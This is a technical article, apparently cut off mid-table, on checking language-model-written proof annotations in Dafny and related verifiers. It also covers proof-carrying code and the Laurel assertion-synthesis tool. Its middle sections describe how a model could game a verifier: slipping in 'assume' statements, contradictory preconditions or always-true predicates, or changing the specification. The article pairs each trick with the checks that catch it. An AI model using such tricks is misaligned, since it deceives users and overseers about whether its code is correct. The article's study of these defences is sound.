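# Using checkable proof annotations to verify machine-generated programs

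## How automatic verifiers work and what annotations do

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written statement of what it must do. The proof covers every possible input, whereas a test checks only the inputs it runs. An automatic program verifier automates much of this proof by turning the program and the statement into a logical formula and passing the formula to a theorem prover. Examples include Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier; Verus, which verifies programs in the systems language Rust; and GNATprove, which verifies programs in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada for safety-critical software.

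Verification is only partly automatic. A verifier often rejects a correct program until someone adds further facts to the text, and finding the right facts has long been slow work for specialists. Language models now do much of this work. Whether to rely on the result depends on how the added facts can logically affect the verdict, regardless of who or what wrote them.

### Three parts of one text

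A verified program combines executable code, a specification, and proof annotations in one file. The specification formally states what the code must do, mainly through preconditions, which callers guarantee, and postconditions, which the code guarantees in return. The proof annotations only help the verifier find a proof.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) shows a small Dafny method with its code, specification and annotations in three colours. The method uses a loop to add up the integers from 0 to n. Its specification consists of a precondition that n is not negative and a postcondition that the result equals n*(n+1)/2. Its annotations are two loop invariants (statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it) and a closing assertion that the counter has reached n. Deleting the annotations doesn't change the sums the method computes, but it removes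 the facts from which the verifier derived the postcondition. If the postcondition were deleted instead, the verifier would have almost nothing left to prove.

A person has to read the specification carefully, because "verified" means only that the code meets it. Breen and colleagues compiled their verified solutions to programming-contest problems into Python and ran them on the contests' own tests. Of 75 verified solutions to the easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The specifications defined what the programs had to return but mostly set no limits on running time or memory.

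The annotations are not part of the compiled program. Dafny's compiler leaves out specifications and all ghost code, which is code that exists only for the proof.

### From program to verification condition

The example for the rest of this section has one line of executable code. In Dafny's notation:

```
method Product(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures exists k :: y == 2 * k
{
  y := x * (x + 1);
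}
```

The postcondition requires that y = 2*k for some integer k, meaning that y is even. It holds for every x because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

A verifier checks this program without running it, by computing a verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program meets its specification. In *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, Barnett and Leino describe how this works in Spec#, a Microsoft verifier for an extension of C#. The verifier first translates the source into a language with only a few kinds of statements. It then cuts each loop at its invariant, gives a variable a new name at each assignment, and computes one formula from the result. Preconditions become assumptions at the start of the code, and postconditions become assertions at the end. Barnett and Leino prove that if the formula is valid, the program is correct. Dafny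 works similarly. An intermediate tool called Boogie produces the formulas, and Z3 tries to prove them. Z3 is an SMT solver, an automatic theorem prover for formulas about integers, arrays and other data that programs use.

The method for computing the formula goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in the 1970s. Take a statement S and a condition Q that should hold after it. The weakest precondition, wp(S, Q), is the least demanding condition on the state before S which guarantees that S does not go wrong and ends in a state where Q holds. Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, lists the rules for five statements, which are enough to encode ordinary programs:

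- **Assignment:** wp(x := E, Q) = Q with E in place of x
- **Assertion:** wp(assert P, Q) = P and Q
- **Assumption:** wp(assume P, Q) = P implies Q
- **Sequence:** wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q))
- **Choice:** wp(S or T, Q) = wp(S, Q) and wp(T, Q)

"S or T" stands for an arbitrary choice between two statements. Putting the rule for sequences together with those for assertions and assumptions gives the two equations on which everything below depends:

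- wp(assert P; S, Q) = P and wp(S, Q)
- wp(assume P; S, Q) = P implies wp(S, Q)

The statements "assert P" and "assume P" both do nothing when P is true. When P is false, an assertion counts as an error, whereas an assumption blocks, meaning that the execution stops there and the verifier ignores it. The tiny language uses assumptions to express conditionals. "If B then S else T" becomes a choice between (assume B; S) and (assume not B; T), and in any state exactly one of the two can proceed.

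For the example, the rule for assignment does all the work. It puts x*(x+1) in place of y in the postcondition, and the verification condition is:

for every integer x there is an integer k with x*(x+1) = 2*k

The remaining statement is about integers and no longer refers to the program. A real verifier also adds proof obligations that nobody wrote down, such as that no divisor is zero and that every array index is within bounds.

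### Why a solver can fail on a true condition

A solver may fail to prove that condition even though it is true. One reason is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution, which Yuri Matiyasevich finished proving in 1970. Any solver for formulas of this kind must therefore leave some undecided, however much computing time it gets.

Arithmetic that only adds variables and multiplies them by constants is decidable, so solvers can use procedures that always reach an answer. This guarantee doesn't cover products of variables, such as the x*x in the expansion of x*(x+1). Solvers handle such nonlinear arithmetic with heuristics, which work on some formulas, fail on others and can take a long time. An option list for Dafny, reproduced at linuxmanpag.es, includes a switch that reduces Z3's use of facts about multiplication and division but requires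 more manual work.

Quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") cause a different problem. SMT solvers usually prove a formula by refuting its negation. Leino describes how Simplify, the solver behind an early Java checker, negates the formula and searches for values that make the negation true. Here the negation is that some x exists for which x*(x+1) differs from 2*k for every k. To refute it, the solver has to pick a particular k and derive a contradiction. There are infinitely many terms to try, and solvers choose among them using patterns called triggers. The term a person would try first, x*(x+1)/2 with integer division, still leaves the solver to prove that x*(x+1) is even, because otherwise doubling the result doesn't give back x*(x+1).

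Other true conditions need induction, which SMT solvers usually cannot carry out unaided, according to Verus's documentation. The Verus guide's chapter *Recursive exec and proof functions, proofs by induction* gives the example of a function that adds up 0 + 1 + ... + n in a 32-bit integer, under the precondition that the final total fits into 32 bits. No partial total exceeds the final one, so no addition can overflow. A version that makes the recursive call before adding verifies without help, because Verus has to prove the bound for the next smaller number at each call anyway. A second version, which adds before calling itself, is also correct, but Verus reports a possible overflow. To rule this out, the programmer has to write an inductive proof that the totals never decrease as n grows.

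The rule for choice copies Q into both branches, so a series of conditionals can produce a formula exponentially larger than the program. Leino points out that naming Q and writing it once shortens the formula but hardly helps the prover, which still has to process Q twice. He analyses a remedy that rewrites the program without assignments and then computes a logically equivalent formula with less repetition.

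A solver that runs into any of this may search until it reaches a time limit. In Dafny, the solver can prove the condition, return a counterexample, or fail to decide, either by answering "unknown" or by timing out. Dafny does not guarantee that a counterexample violates the assertion in question. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the program is wrong or the proof is missing. The scheme depends on acceptance being unambiguous, which it is because the solver has proved the condition.

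### The example with annotations

Here is the same method with a proof that spells out the schoolbook argument:

```
method Product(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures exists k :: y == 2 * k
{
  y := x * (x + 1);
  ghost var w: int;
  if x % 2 == 0 {
    w := (x / 2) * (x + 1);
  } else {
    w := x * ((x + 1) / 2);
  }
  assert y == 2 * w;
}
```

Everything after the first line of the body is annotation. The conditional is a case split: it divides the proof into a case for even x and a case for odd x. The ghost variable w holds a witness, a particular value for the k that the postcondition requires. The assertion at the end links the witness to y. (This is an illustration. Some solvers may prove the bare version, and others may need only one of these hints.)

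With x = 7, the program computes y = 7*8 = 56. Since 7 is odd, the second branch sets w = 7*(8/2) = 28, and the assertion y = 2*w holds because 56 = 2*28. With x = 6, y is 6*7 = 42 and the first branch sets w = 3*7 = 21, so the assertion holds again.

The verifier has to cover all x together. Working backwards with the rules, it obtains this condition:

- if x is even, then x*(x+1) = 2*((x/2)*(x+1)), and there is a k with x*(x+1) = 2*k
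- if x is odd, then x*(x+1) = 2*(x*((x+1)/2)), and there is a k with x*(x+1) = 2*k

The original condition still appears once in each line, and the annotations make the formula longer and more demanding. They help because "P and R" is equivalent to "P and (P implies R)", so a solver that has proved P may use it when proving R. In the even case, P follows from multiplying both sides of x = 2*(x/2) by x+1. The solver can then prove the existential statement in one step by taking k to be w, without searching for a witness.

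A common trick is to replace a "there exists" in a specification with a computed value. *The Spirit of Ghost Code* (Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich, 2016) does this for a helper function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The function carries two numbers, a and b, from call to call, and its first specification requires that, for some k, they are the k-th Fibonacci number and the next one. The paper then adds k as a ghost argument and increases it by one at every call. The helper function's specification no longer needs the quantifier, so the proof is easier to automate.

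### Kinds of annotation

The case split, the witness and the assertion belong to a larger repertoire. Dafny's manual has a long table of rewritings to try when an assertion fails, many of which split a statement into cases or supply a term. For Verus, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, count how often proofs in existing software use features such as induction, proof by contradiction and special solvers for bit operations. The main kinds are these:

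| Annotation | What it contributes | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate assertion | A fact at one point in the code | The fact, at that point |
| Case split | Separate proofs for separate situations | Each case, and that the cases cover everything |
| Witness for a "there exists" statement | A particular value | That the statement holds for this value |
| Instance of a "for all" statement | The statement applied to one term | That the term meets the statement's conditions |
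| Lemma | A separately proved statement that other proofs can use | The lemma's own proof, and its preconditions at every use |
| Loop invariant | A summary of what the loop preserves | That it holds on entry and survives each pass |
| Chain of calculation | The steps between two expressions | Each step |
| Termination measure | A quantity that shrinks | That it shrinks at every recursive call or pass |
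| Choice of method | A special procedure, e.g. for nonlinear arithmetic or bit operations | The same fact, by that procedure |
| Restriction of scope | Fewer facts in view of the solver | The same facts, from fewer premises |

The annotation in the last row takes information away because the solver has to combine each extra fact with all the others. Dafny's manual lists surplus facts among the causes of slow proofs, and even a true assertion can make a later proof time out. Dafny's "assert ... by" form therefore discards the steps supporting an assertion as soon as the solver has proved it. A timeout is the most harm a true assertion can do, as the rules for weakest preconditions show.

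### Why a hint needs no trust

Suppose that a language model supplies an assertion P and nobody knows anything about P. It may be false or irrelevant, or the model may have meant to deceive. One line settles what it can achieve:

wp(assert P; S, Q) = P and wp(S, Q), which implies wp(S, Q)

If the verifier proves the condition for a program annotated with an assertion P, the condition for the program without P is also true. This holds even when code comes before the assertion, because a stronger condition after that code yields a condition before it that is at least as strong. Barnett and Leino use this property, the monotonicity of weakest preconditions (wp), in their own proof. At worst, adding P makes the verifier reject a correct program.

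If we replace the line of executable code with y := x*x but keep the annotations, the program is wrong. For x = 7 it computes 49, the witness is still 28, and the assertion becomes 49 = 56, so the verifier must reject it. Assertions only add to what the verifier must prove, so changing or removing this one would not help. The postcondition would still require an integer k with 49 = 2*k, and there is none.

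A case split in ghost code gets the same treatment. Remove the final assertion first, by the argument just given. What remains is a split on some condition B, followed by a postcondition Q that does not mention the ghost variable. Since neither branch changes anything in Q, the verification condition reduces to:

(B implies Q) and (not B implies Q), which together imply Q

A case split can use any condition B, though a pointless one takes the solver some extra time. The verifier encodes a conditional by assuming B in one branch and "not B" in the other. These assumptions are harmless only because every state satisfies one of them. If a split omitted a case, some states would go unexamined, so for constructs that list their cases, Dafny generates an obligation to prove that the list is complete.

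An assumption that stands alone breaks the argument. Its rule gives "P implies wp(S, Q)", which is weaker than wp(S, Q), so proving it proves less. Take the wrong program again and add one line:

```
  y := x * x;
  assume exists k :: y == 2 * k;
```

The verification condition now states that if x*x is even, then x*x is even. The solver proves this immediately, but the program still returns 49 for x = 7. The proof ignores that execution because it violates the assumption, which the program does not check when it runs. "assume false" rules out every execution that reaches it, so everything after it becomes provable, whatever the code does.

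Dafny's "assume" statement is meant for work in progress: a programmer assumes a fact, finishes the rest of the proof, and comes back to prove the fact. Dafny warns about each assumption, but a programmer can silence the warning with the "axiom" attribute. A lemma without a body has the same effect as an assumption, because any proof that uses it relies on a statement nobody has proved. Assertions and assumptions look much alike, since each is a keyword followed by a formula, and a model generating a file to pass the verifier can write either, so whoever checks the file has to tell them apart.

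### What the argument requires

**Ghost code must not change the program's state.** The reduction of the case split relied on branches that change nothing in Q. If ghost code could assign to y, a model could add the ghost statement y := 2*w to the wrong program. The verifier would then treat y as even, but the compiler would remove the statement and the user would get 49. Computing the verification condition doesn't prevent this because, as Filliâtre and colleagues note, it doesn't need to distinguish ghost code from regular code. A separate check is needed. They use a type system that tracks which values are ghost and which expressions have effects, and they prove that erasing the ghost parts of any program that passes this check doesn't change its result. They implemented the same ideas, with many extensions, in the verifier Why3. AdaCore, the company behind GNATprove, describes similar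 rules for SPARK that GNATprove enforces.

Some errors involving ghost fields are easy to miss. If two records differ only in a ghost field, they compare as different during verification but as equal at run time, because the compiler has removed the field. A program that branches on that comparison would then take a different path when it runs than it did in the proof.

**Ghost code must terminate, and so must recursive lemmas.** A lemma is a piece of ghost code with a specification, and a proof uses it by calling it. Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *LAUREL*, describe how the verifier treats such a call: it asserts the lemma's preconditions and then assumes its postconditions. This assumption is legitimate because the verifier proves the postconditions elsewhere, from the lemma's own body. Now consider a lemma whose body calls the lemma itself:

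```
lemma Anything()
  ensures false
{
  Anything();
}
```

The call in the lemma's body contributes "assume false", and the postcondition requires "assert false". The verification condition is therefore "false implies false", which is true. Without a further check, the verifier would accept the lemma, and any method could call it, obtain false, and prove any statement, such as that 49 is even.

Verus' guide includes the same circular lemma as a warning, and Verus rejects it because its recursion does not terminate. A recursive lemma must have a measure that gets smaller at each recursive call and cannot fall below zero. The guide's lemma that the totals 0 + 1 + ... + n never decrease as n grows meets this requirement. To prove the statement for j, it calls itself for j - 1, so it assumes only a smaller instance, until it reaches j = 0, which needs no call. The decreasing measure makes this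 ordinary mathematical induction rather than circular reasoning.

Recursive definitions also need checking, because one that never terminates can introduce a contradiction. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* gives the example of a function that would have to satisfy bogus(3) = bogus(3) + 1, which implies 0 = 1. *Proofs of termination*, from the guide to F*, another language for verified programming, gives a looping function whose result would be a proof of False.

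An executable function that loops forever, by contrast, never returns, so its caller never gets to rely on the postcondition. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* therefore treats termination of executable functions as a default check that the programmer can switch off, and Barnett and Leino's definition of a correct program includes programs that run forever. Depending on the settings, "verified" may mean only that any answer the program gives is right.

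**The verifier has to be sound.** The derivations above show that correctly proving the right formula is enough, but a bug in the program that generates the formula or in the solver could still make the verifier accept an incorrect program. Both are therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a "verified" result to be reliable. The trusted base does not include the model that wrote the annotations.

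**The model must not change the code or the specification it receives.** Each derivation compares two programs with the same S and Q. A model that weakens the postcondition to "true", or swaps the algorithm for a simpler one, can get a sound proof about a different task. Catching this requires a task-integrity check, which mechanically confirms that the model changed neither the code nor the specification. Yang and colleagues give their agents such a checker for Verus.

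The comparison must catch added preconditions and redefined predicates as well as missing clauses. Breen and colleagues extract all precondition and postcondition clauses from the original file and from the model's version, and require that every original clause still be present. They also search the file for assumptions, axioms and other ways around the proof. But a model can keep every clause and add the precondition "requires false" to a method, whose body then verifies trivially because no state satisfies the precondition. A model can also keep the postcondition word for word but redefine a predicate in it to be always true. Breen and colleagues use another language model to look for such redefinitions. Their criteria for a valid solution on their own benchmark are stricter and forbid any change to the given specification, definitions and functions. This rule is the better safeguard because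 a program can enforce it by comparing the two files exactly, without anyone having to trust a second model's judgment.

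## Proof-carrying code: the supplier proves, the user checks

The idea of accepting a stranger's program because it comes with a checkable proof is older than language models. By the mid-1990s, most workstation operating systems let applications install small pieces of code in the kernel, the core of the system, which has access to all memory. Faulty or hostile code there could damage any part of the system. One defence was to check every memory access while the code ran, which slowed it down. Another was to accept only digitally signed code, but a signature shows only who sent the code, and a trusted sender can sign an unsafe program.

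Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The supplier has to prove that the code is safe, and the user of the code (here, the kernel) only checks the proof.

### How the exchange works

The user first publishes a safety policy. It contains a procedure for computing a verification condition from machine code, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the user guarantees when it calls the code. The supplier computes the verification condition, proves it, and sends the user the machine code and the proof. The user then recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof proves it.

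The computation runs backwards through the program, as in the Dafny example above. Each read from memory adds the condition that the address is readable, and each write adds the condition that it is writable.

Necula and Lee illustrate this with a table inside the kernel. Each entry has two words, a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. An application may read both words of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the application's code with the address of the tag in register r0. In plainer notation than the original assembly language, the code is:

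```
1  r1 := r0 + 8            (address of the data word)
2  r0 := memory[r0 + 8]    (the data word)
3  r2 := memory[r1 - 8]    (the tag)
4  r0 := r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, skip line 6
6  memory[r1] := r0
7  return
```

The verification condition states that, for every r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies three things:

- r0 + 8 is readable (line 2)
- (r0 + 8) - 8 is readable (line 3)
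- if the word at (r0 + 8) - 8 is not zero, r0 + 8 is writable (line 6)

The precondition guarantees all this for r0, but the proof must show it for (r0 + 8) - 8, so the proof must also establish that (r0 + 8) - 8 = r0. Registers hold only 64 bits and sums can wrap around, so the rule for this equation applies only if r0 is a valid register value, which the precondition also guarantees.

Necula and Lee write each proof as an expression in a typed language, the Edinburgh Logical Framework. Each formula corresponds to a type, and an expression has that type only if it is a valid proof of the formula. Checking a proof therefore means type-checking the expression, which involves no search. Their checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example.

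### What tampering can achieve

If somebody deletes line 5, the code always writes to the data word. The user then computes a stronger third condition from the altered code, which requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The enclosed proof doesn't prove this condition, and no other proof can, because the precondition permits the write only when the tag is not zero. If somebody alters the proof instead, the checker rejects it because it either breaks a rule or proves some other formula.

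Some changes do pass the check. If line 4 adds 2 instead of 1, the old proof still passes because the verification condition doesn't include the value written and so stays the same. The program now computes a different result, but it accesses the same memory under the same conditions, so it is as safe as before. Somebody could also replace both the code and the proof. If the new proof is valid for the new code, the new code is safe.

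This can be shown to work without listing every possible attack. The user computes the verification condition from the same code that will run, so the supplier cannot choose what must be proved. Necula and Lee's safety theorem concerns an imaginary processor that checks every memory access and gets stuck when a check fails. It states that code whose verification condition has a proof never gets stuck on this processor, provided it starts in a state that satisfies the precondition. A real processor can therefore run the code without the checks.

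An unsafe program can pass the check only if something on the user's side is faulty. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) says the user has to trust the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. The policy is harder to be sure of because it includes the axioms, and a false axiom could make a false verification condition provable. Necula says he chose the axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose.

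### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small routine that examines each packet arriving from a network and determines whether an application should receive it. Necula and Lee wrote four of them in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch memory, to write only to the scratch memory, and to jump only forwards, which ruled out endless loops. The policy also protected certain registers. The postcondition was "true", so nothing required a filter to select the right packets, and one that rejected every packet would have passed.

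| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Once the kernel had checked them, the filters ran without any safety checks. Filters for the standard BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, were about ten times slower. Necula reports that filters written in a safe subset of Modula-3 took twice as long. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers had optimised their assembly code by hand.

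Software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into machine code, gives a cleaner comparison because Necula and Lee inserted the checks into the same hand-written filters. The versions with proofs ran about 25% faster. For the TCP filter, this speedup made up for the proof-checking time after 28,000 packets, or about half a minute of traffic on the university network where they recorded their data. Compared with the BSD Packet Filter, the TCP filter with a proof made up for that time after 1,200 packets.

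The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, and sometimes a programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic to it. The filters were also easy cases, since none contains a loop. For a checksum routine with a loop, the researchers had to write the loop invariant by hand and ship it with the code. The user doesn't have to trust the invariant, because the proof has to cover it too. But Necula doubted that writing invariants by hand would scale to programs of realistic size. He expected more from compilers that produce proofs as they translate. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated one that turns Java bytecode into machine code with a proof of type safety. This method works for properties that the source language already guarantees.

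### A language model as the supplier

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, apply the scheme to code completions, which are code that a language model suggests to a programmer. The supplier is the company that runs the model, and the user is a programmer who doesn't know formal logic and may not read the suggestion closely.

Such a user can't write a specification for every task. Kamran and colleagues therefore do as Necula and Lee did and prove a general safety property. The user writes no logic, but picks a property from a list in ordinary language, for example that no file path contains "..". All operations with side effects, such as opening or writing a file, have to go through a fixed set of functions, and the chosen property becomes a precondition of these functions. When the model's code calls one of them, Dafny requires a proof of the precondition, as it does for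 any call. If Dafny rejects the code, the tool returns the error messages to the model, which gets at most five attempts.

This protects the user only if the code has no other way to reach the file system and the preconditions imply the property. The design calls for a generator to insert the preconditions automatically, but the researchers inserted them by hand in the prototype.

The researchers tried the prototype on one task: a function that takes a file name and appends it to the path of a fixed directory, /home/user/documents/. The danger is path traversal, in which a name such as ../../etc/passwd leads out of the directory. Without the tool, GPT-4 wrote Python code that joined the two strings without any checks. With the tool, it wrote a Dafny function that calls Join, a function from the fixed set to which the researchers had attached eleven preconditions. Dafny accepted the first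 attempt, which used about 3,350 tokens and cost about 11 cents.

The accepted function doesn't test the file name either. Its two-line body names the directory and calls Join. GPT-4 satisfied Join's preconditions by adding preconditions to the new function, including one that the name contains no dangerous pattern. The caller must now exclude names such as ../../etc/passwd. If the caller is verified Dafny code, Dafny will require a proof that the preconditions hold, and some code will eventually have to test the input. If unverified code calls the function with a name typed by a stranger, the proof offers no protection.

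A model that writes preconditions can also write contradictory ones, under which any body verifies. Kamran and colleagues checked for this by adding "assert false" to the body. If Dafny had proved the assertion, no call could have met the preconditions. Dafny's failure to prove it is weaker evidence that the preconditions can be met, since a solver can also fail to prove true conditions. The researchers then read the code to confirm that it did the task.

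The case study therefore shows that the parts work together, but a single task gives little evidence of how often the method succeeds. The comparison with Python is also unequal, because the Python prompt didn't mention safety, while the Dafny prompt listed the preconditions and included five worked examples. Later systems, such as AxDafny by Breen and colleagues, address the harder problem of proving that generated code meets a specification of the whole task.

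### A full proof and a hint

In Necula and Lee's scheme, the supplier sends every step of the proof. A Dafny file contains only hints. An assertion, for example, states a fact but not how it follows from the facts before it. To check the file, the user has to run Dafny again, and the solver has to find the proof again using the hints.

This enlarges the trusted base. The user now relies on Dafny, the tool that generates the formulas and the solver, whereas Necula and Lee's user relied on a generator of formulas and five pages of C. In *bpf*, a November 2025 proposal to the Linux kernel's developers, Sun writes that solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, compared with about 5,000 for the proposed proof checker.

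The user's proof search also takes time. In the packet-filter experiment, finding a proof took thousands of times longer than checking it. Good hints shorten the search, but every user has to repeat it, and the outcome is less predictable. A solver that succeeds on the supplier's server may run out of time on a laptop. Kamran and colleagues describe their user as "low-resourced", and a checker of full proofs would suit such a user better than Dafny. Their design would also work with proof assistants such as Lean, which would bring it closer to the original proof-carrying code scheme.

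Full proofs can be very large. Before Linux runs a program for eBPF, a successor of the BSD Packet Filter, a verifier inside the kernel analyses it. The analysis is imprecise and rejects some safe programs. Sun's patches let the verifier use a proof from a solver outside the kernel when its own analysis is not enough, and with them the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected before. In one example, a computation can only produce 0 or -134, so a branch that requires -136 can never run. The solver's proof of this has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes, although a person can see it in a moment. The largest proof that Sun tested is 8.4 megabytes, and the checker processes it in about three seconds.

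*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) follows the 1996 design more closely. The supplier's certificate contains the loop invariants as well as the proof steps, and the kernel does not search for invariants or call a solver. The prototype is preliminary and handles only some eBPF programs.

Language models can supply full proofs too. In Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, the model writes a script of commands from which the assistant builds a complete proof. A small core program checks every step of that proof, so the user doesn't need to trust the script, however much search it involves. *P$^{3}$* (2026) uses Lean in this way for generated programs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, describes a larger proof in Rocq. The programming agent Claude Code wrote about 6,000 lines to show that one compiler pass preserves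 the meaning of terminating programs, while researchers guided it and reviewed the result. In Dafny, the solver fills in so many steps that a proof may lack only one line.

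## Laurel: supplying one missing assertion in Dafny

A set contains each value only once, so the set of values in a sequence is never larger than the sequence. Dafny's standard library has a lemma that states this, and Dafny cannot prove it without one particular assertion. Slightly simplified, the lemma is:

```
lemma SetNoLarger(xs: seq<int>)
  ensures |ToSet(xs)| <= |xs|
{
  if |xs| != 0 {
    assert ToSet(xs) == ToSet(DropLast(xs)) + {Last(xs)};
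    SetNoLarger(DropLast(xs));
  }
}
```

The bars stand for the number of elements, and the plus sign between two sets stands for their union. DropLast removes the final entry of a sequence, and Last returns it. The proof is by induction. The lemma calls itself on the shorter sequence, so the proof can use the lemma's statement for that sequence. The assertion connects the two sequences by stating that the values in xs are the values in the shorter sequence together with the last entry.

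For xs = [3, 5, 3], the recursive calls go down to the empty sequence, and the proof builds up from there:

| Sequence | Its set, by the assertion | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| [] | {} | 0 ≤ 0 |
| [3] | {} + {3} = {3} | 1 ≤ 1 |
| [3, 5] | {3} + {5} = {3, 5} | 2 ≤ 2 |
| [3, 5, 3] | {3, 5} + {3} = {3, 5} | 2 ≤ 3 |

Each step adds one entry to the sequence and at most one value to the set, so the inequality still holds. In the last step the set doesn't grow, because it already contains 3.

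Without the assertion, the solver has a fact about the size of ToSet(DropLast(xs)) and must prove one about the size of ToSet(xs). The solver chooses which facts to use by matching terms, so it probably fails because the union that links the two sets appears nowhere in the lemma. Once the assertion includes the union, the solver can prove the equation and then the postcondition.

Mugnier and colleagues built Laurel, a tool that uses a language model to write a missing assertion of this kind. They chose assertions because these are by far the most common hints in large Dafny projects. They counted assertions in three codebases that Amazon's engineers maintain: Dafny's standard library; Cedar, which formalises a language for access policies; and DafnyVMC, a library of random-number generators and Monte Carlo algorithms.

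| Codebase | Lines | Assertions | Loop invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library | 18,316 | 1,234 (6.7% of lines) | 99 |
| Cedar | 10,674 | 1,160 (10.8%) | 0 |
| DafnyVMC | 4,064 | 219 (5.3%) | 9 |
| Total | 33,054 | 2,613 (7.9%) | 108 (0.3%) |

Loop invariants are rare here because these projects consist mostly of lemmas, which seldom contain loops. Earlier work on language models and verifiers focused on loop invariants and short textbook programs, so it largely left out the kind of hint these engineers write most often.

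### How Laurel finds the assertion

Laurel starts with a lemma that Dafny rejects and the codebase the lemma comes from. It assumes that a single assertion is missing.

Laurel first runs Dafny and reads the error message, which identifies the condition that Dafny couldn't prove and sometimes the branch of the proof where the problem arose. It uses this information to decide where the assertion should go. This step matters because GPT-4o, the model in the experiments, was bad at it. When GPT-4o had to choose the place itself in one Cedar lemma about parsing decimal numbers, it suggested three assertions, all in the wrong place. One repeated the precondition, one stated a special case of it, and one was false.

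To find where the assertion belongs, Laurel takes the simplified program from which Dafny computes its verification conditions and represents it as a graph of the paths through the proof. It looks for places as close as possible before the failed condition, where an assertion influences the solver most. It also considers earlier blocks that introduce extra assumptions or local variables, because an assertion outside such a block couldn't use them. If the error message names a branch, Laurel discards every place outside that branch.

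A lemma stating that the union of two sets xs and ys is at least as large as either of them shows the effect. The proof picks an element y of ys. If y is also in xs, the proof removes y from both sets, which leaves xr and yr, and calls the lemma on these smaller sets. Dafny reports that it can't prove the postconditions in this branch. The graph alone would allow three places for an assertion, but the branch named in the message leaves only one, right after the recursive call. The proof succeeds with an assertion there that xr + yr equals xs + ys without y. With xs = {1, 2}, ys = {2, 3} and y = 2, both sides are {1, 3}. The recursive call establishes that this union is at least as large as {1} and as {3}. Putting 2 back adds one element to each set and to the union, so the inequalities still hold.

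Laurel marks the place with a placeholder and then looks for examples to show the model. A large codebase often contains an assertion much like the missing one, usually in a proof with a similar structure. Laurel therefore compares the failing lemma with every other lemma that contains an assertion and picks the six assertions whose surrounding proofs are most similar.

The comparison works on two levels. A proof is a sequence of lines, and a line is a sequence of tokens, such as names, brackets and operators. For two sequences s and t with n and m elements, Laurel finds the best way to pair up elements without changing their order. If D(i, j) is the best total for the first i elements of s and the first j elements of t, then:

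- D(i, j) = the largest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1) + the similarity of s's i-th and t's j-th element
- similarity of s and t = D(n, m) divided by the larger of n and m

Laurel compares two lines by applying this formula to their tokens. Any two names count as equal, and any other token equals only itself, so renaming a variable doesn't change the similarity. Laurel compares two proofs by applying the same formula to their lines, using the similarity of two lines in place of the similarity of two tokens.

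For the Cedar lemma about decimal numbers, the missing assertion splits off the first character of a string, so that "123.456" equals "1" followed by "23.456". Laurel found an assertion elsewhere in Cedar that splits the first element off a list in the same way. The two assertions use different names, but 22 of the 35 tokens in the longer one match, a similarity of 0.63. Given this example and the placeholder, GPT-4o wrote the correct assertion.

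In the last step, Laurel takes up to ten candidates from the model, replaces the placeholder with each in turn, and reruns Dafny until it accepts the lemma. Nobody has to judge the candidates, since a bad assertion can at worst make Dafny reject the lemma. If the tenth candidate works, nine bad ones only add computing time.

### Testing on assertions that matter

To test Laurel, the researchers needed proofs that lacked exactly one necessary assertion. They removed assertions from the three codebases one at a time, ran Dafny after each removal, and discarded the cases where the proof still passed. The remaining cases, each a lemma missing one assertion, became the tasks in a benchmark called DafnyGym.

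One lemma states that if two sequences differ, or two elements differ, then appending one element to each sequence gives two different sequences. Its proof contains three assertions. Dafny rejects the lemma if either the first or the third is removed, so each of these became a task. The second was left out because Dafny accepts the lemma without it.

Many of the assertions in the codebases were unnecessary in this sense. Some keep a proof stable when the solver changes, but the researchers think many are left over from proof attempts that engineers never cleaned up. A benchmark that kept them would have counted a model as successful even when it wrote nothing useful. The researchers also dropped any assertion that appeared twice in the same lemma, because the model could have copied it. A solution counts if Dafny accepts the lemma, even if the new assertion differs from the original.

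DafnyGym has 145 tasks: 58 from the standard library, 54 from Cedar and 33 from DafnyVMC. Mugnier and colleagues twice write 143 in their text, but this seems to be a slip. The counts for the three codebases sum to 145, the best result is reported as 82 out of 145, and one of the success rates, 26.2%, is 38 tasks out of 145 but not a whole number of tasks out of 143.

### Which parts of the prompt helped

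The researchers gave GPT-4o ten attempts at each task and varied what the prompt contained:

| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The lemma alone | 6.2% |
| The lemma and Dafny's error message | about 15% |
| The lemma, with new error messages after failed attempts | 29.6% |
| The lemma with a placeholder | 34.4% |
| The lemma with a placeholder, and the error message | 26.2% |
| Six similar examples, no placeholder | 46.8% |
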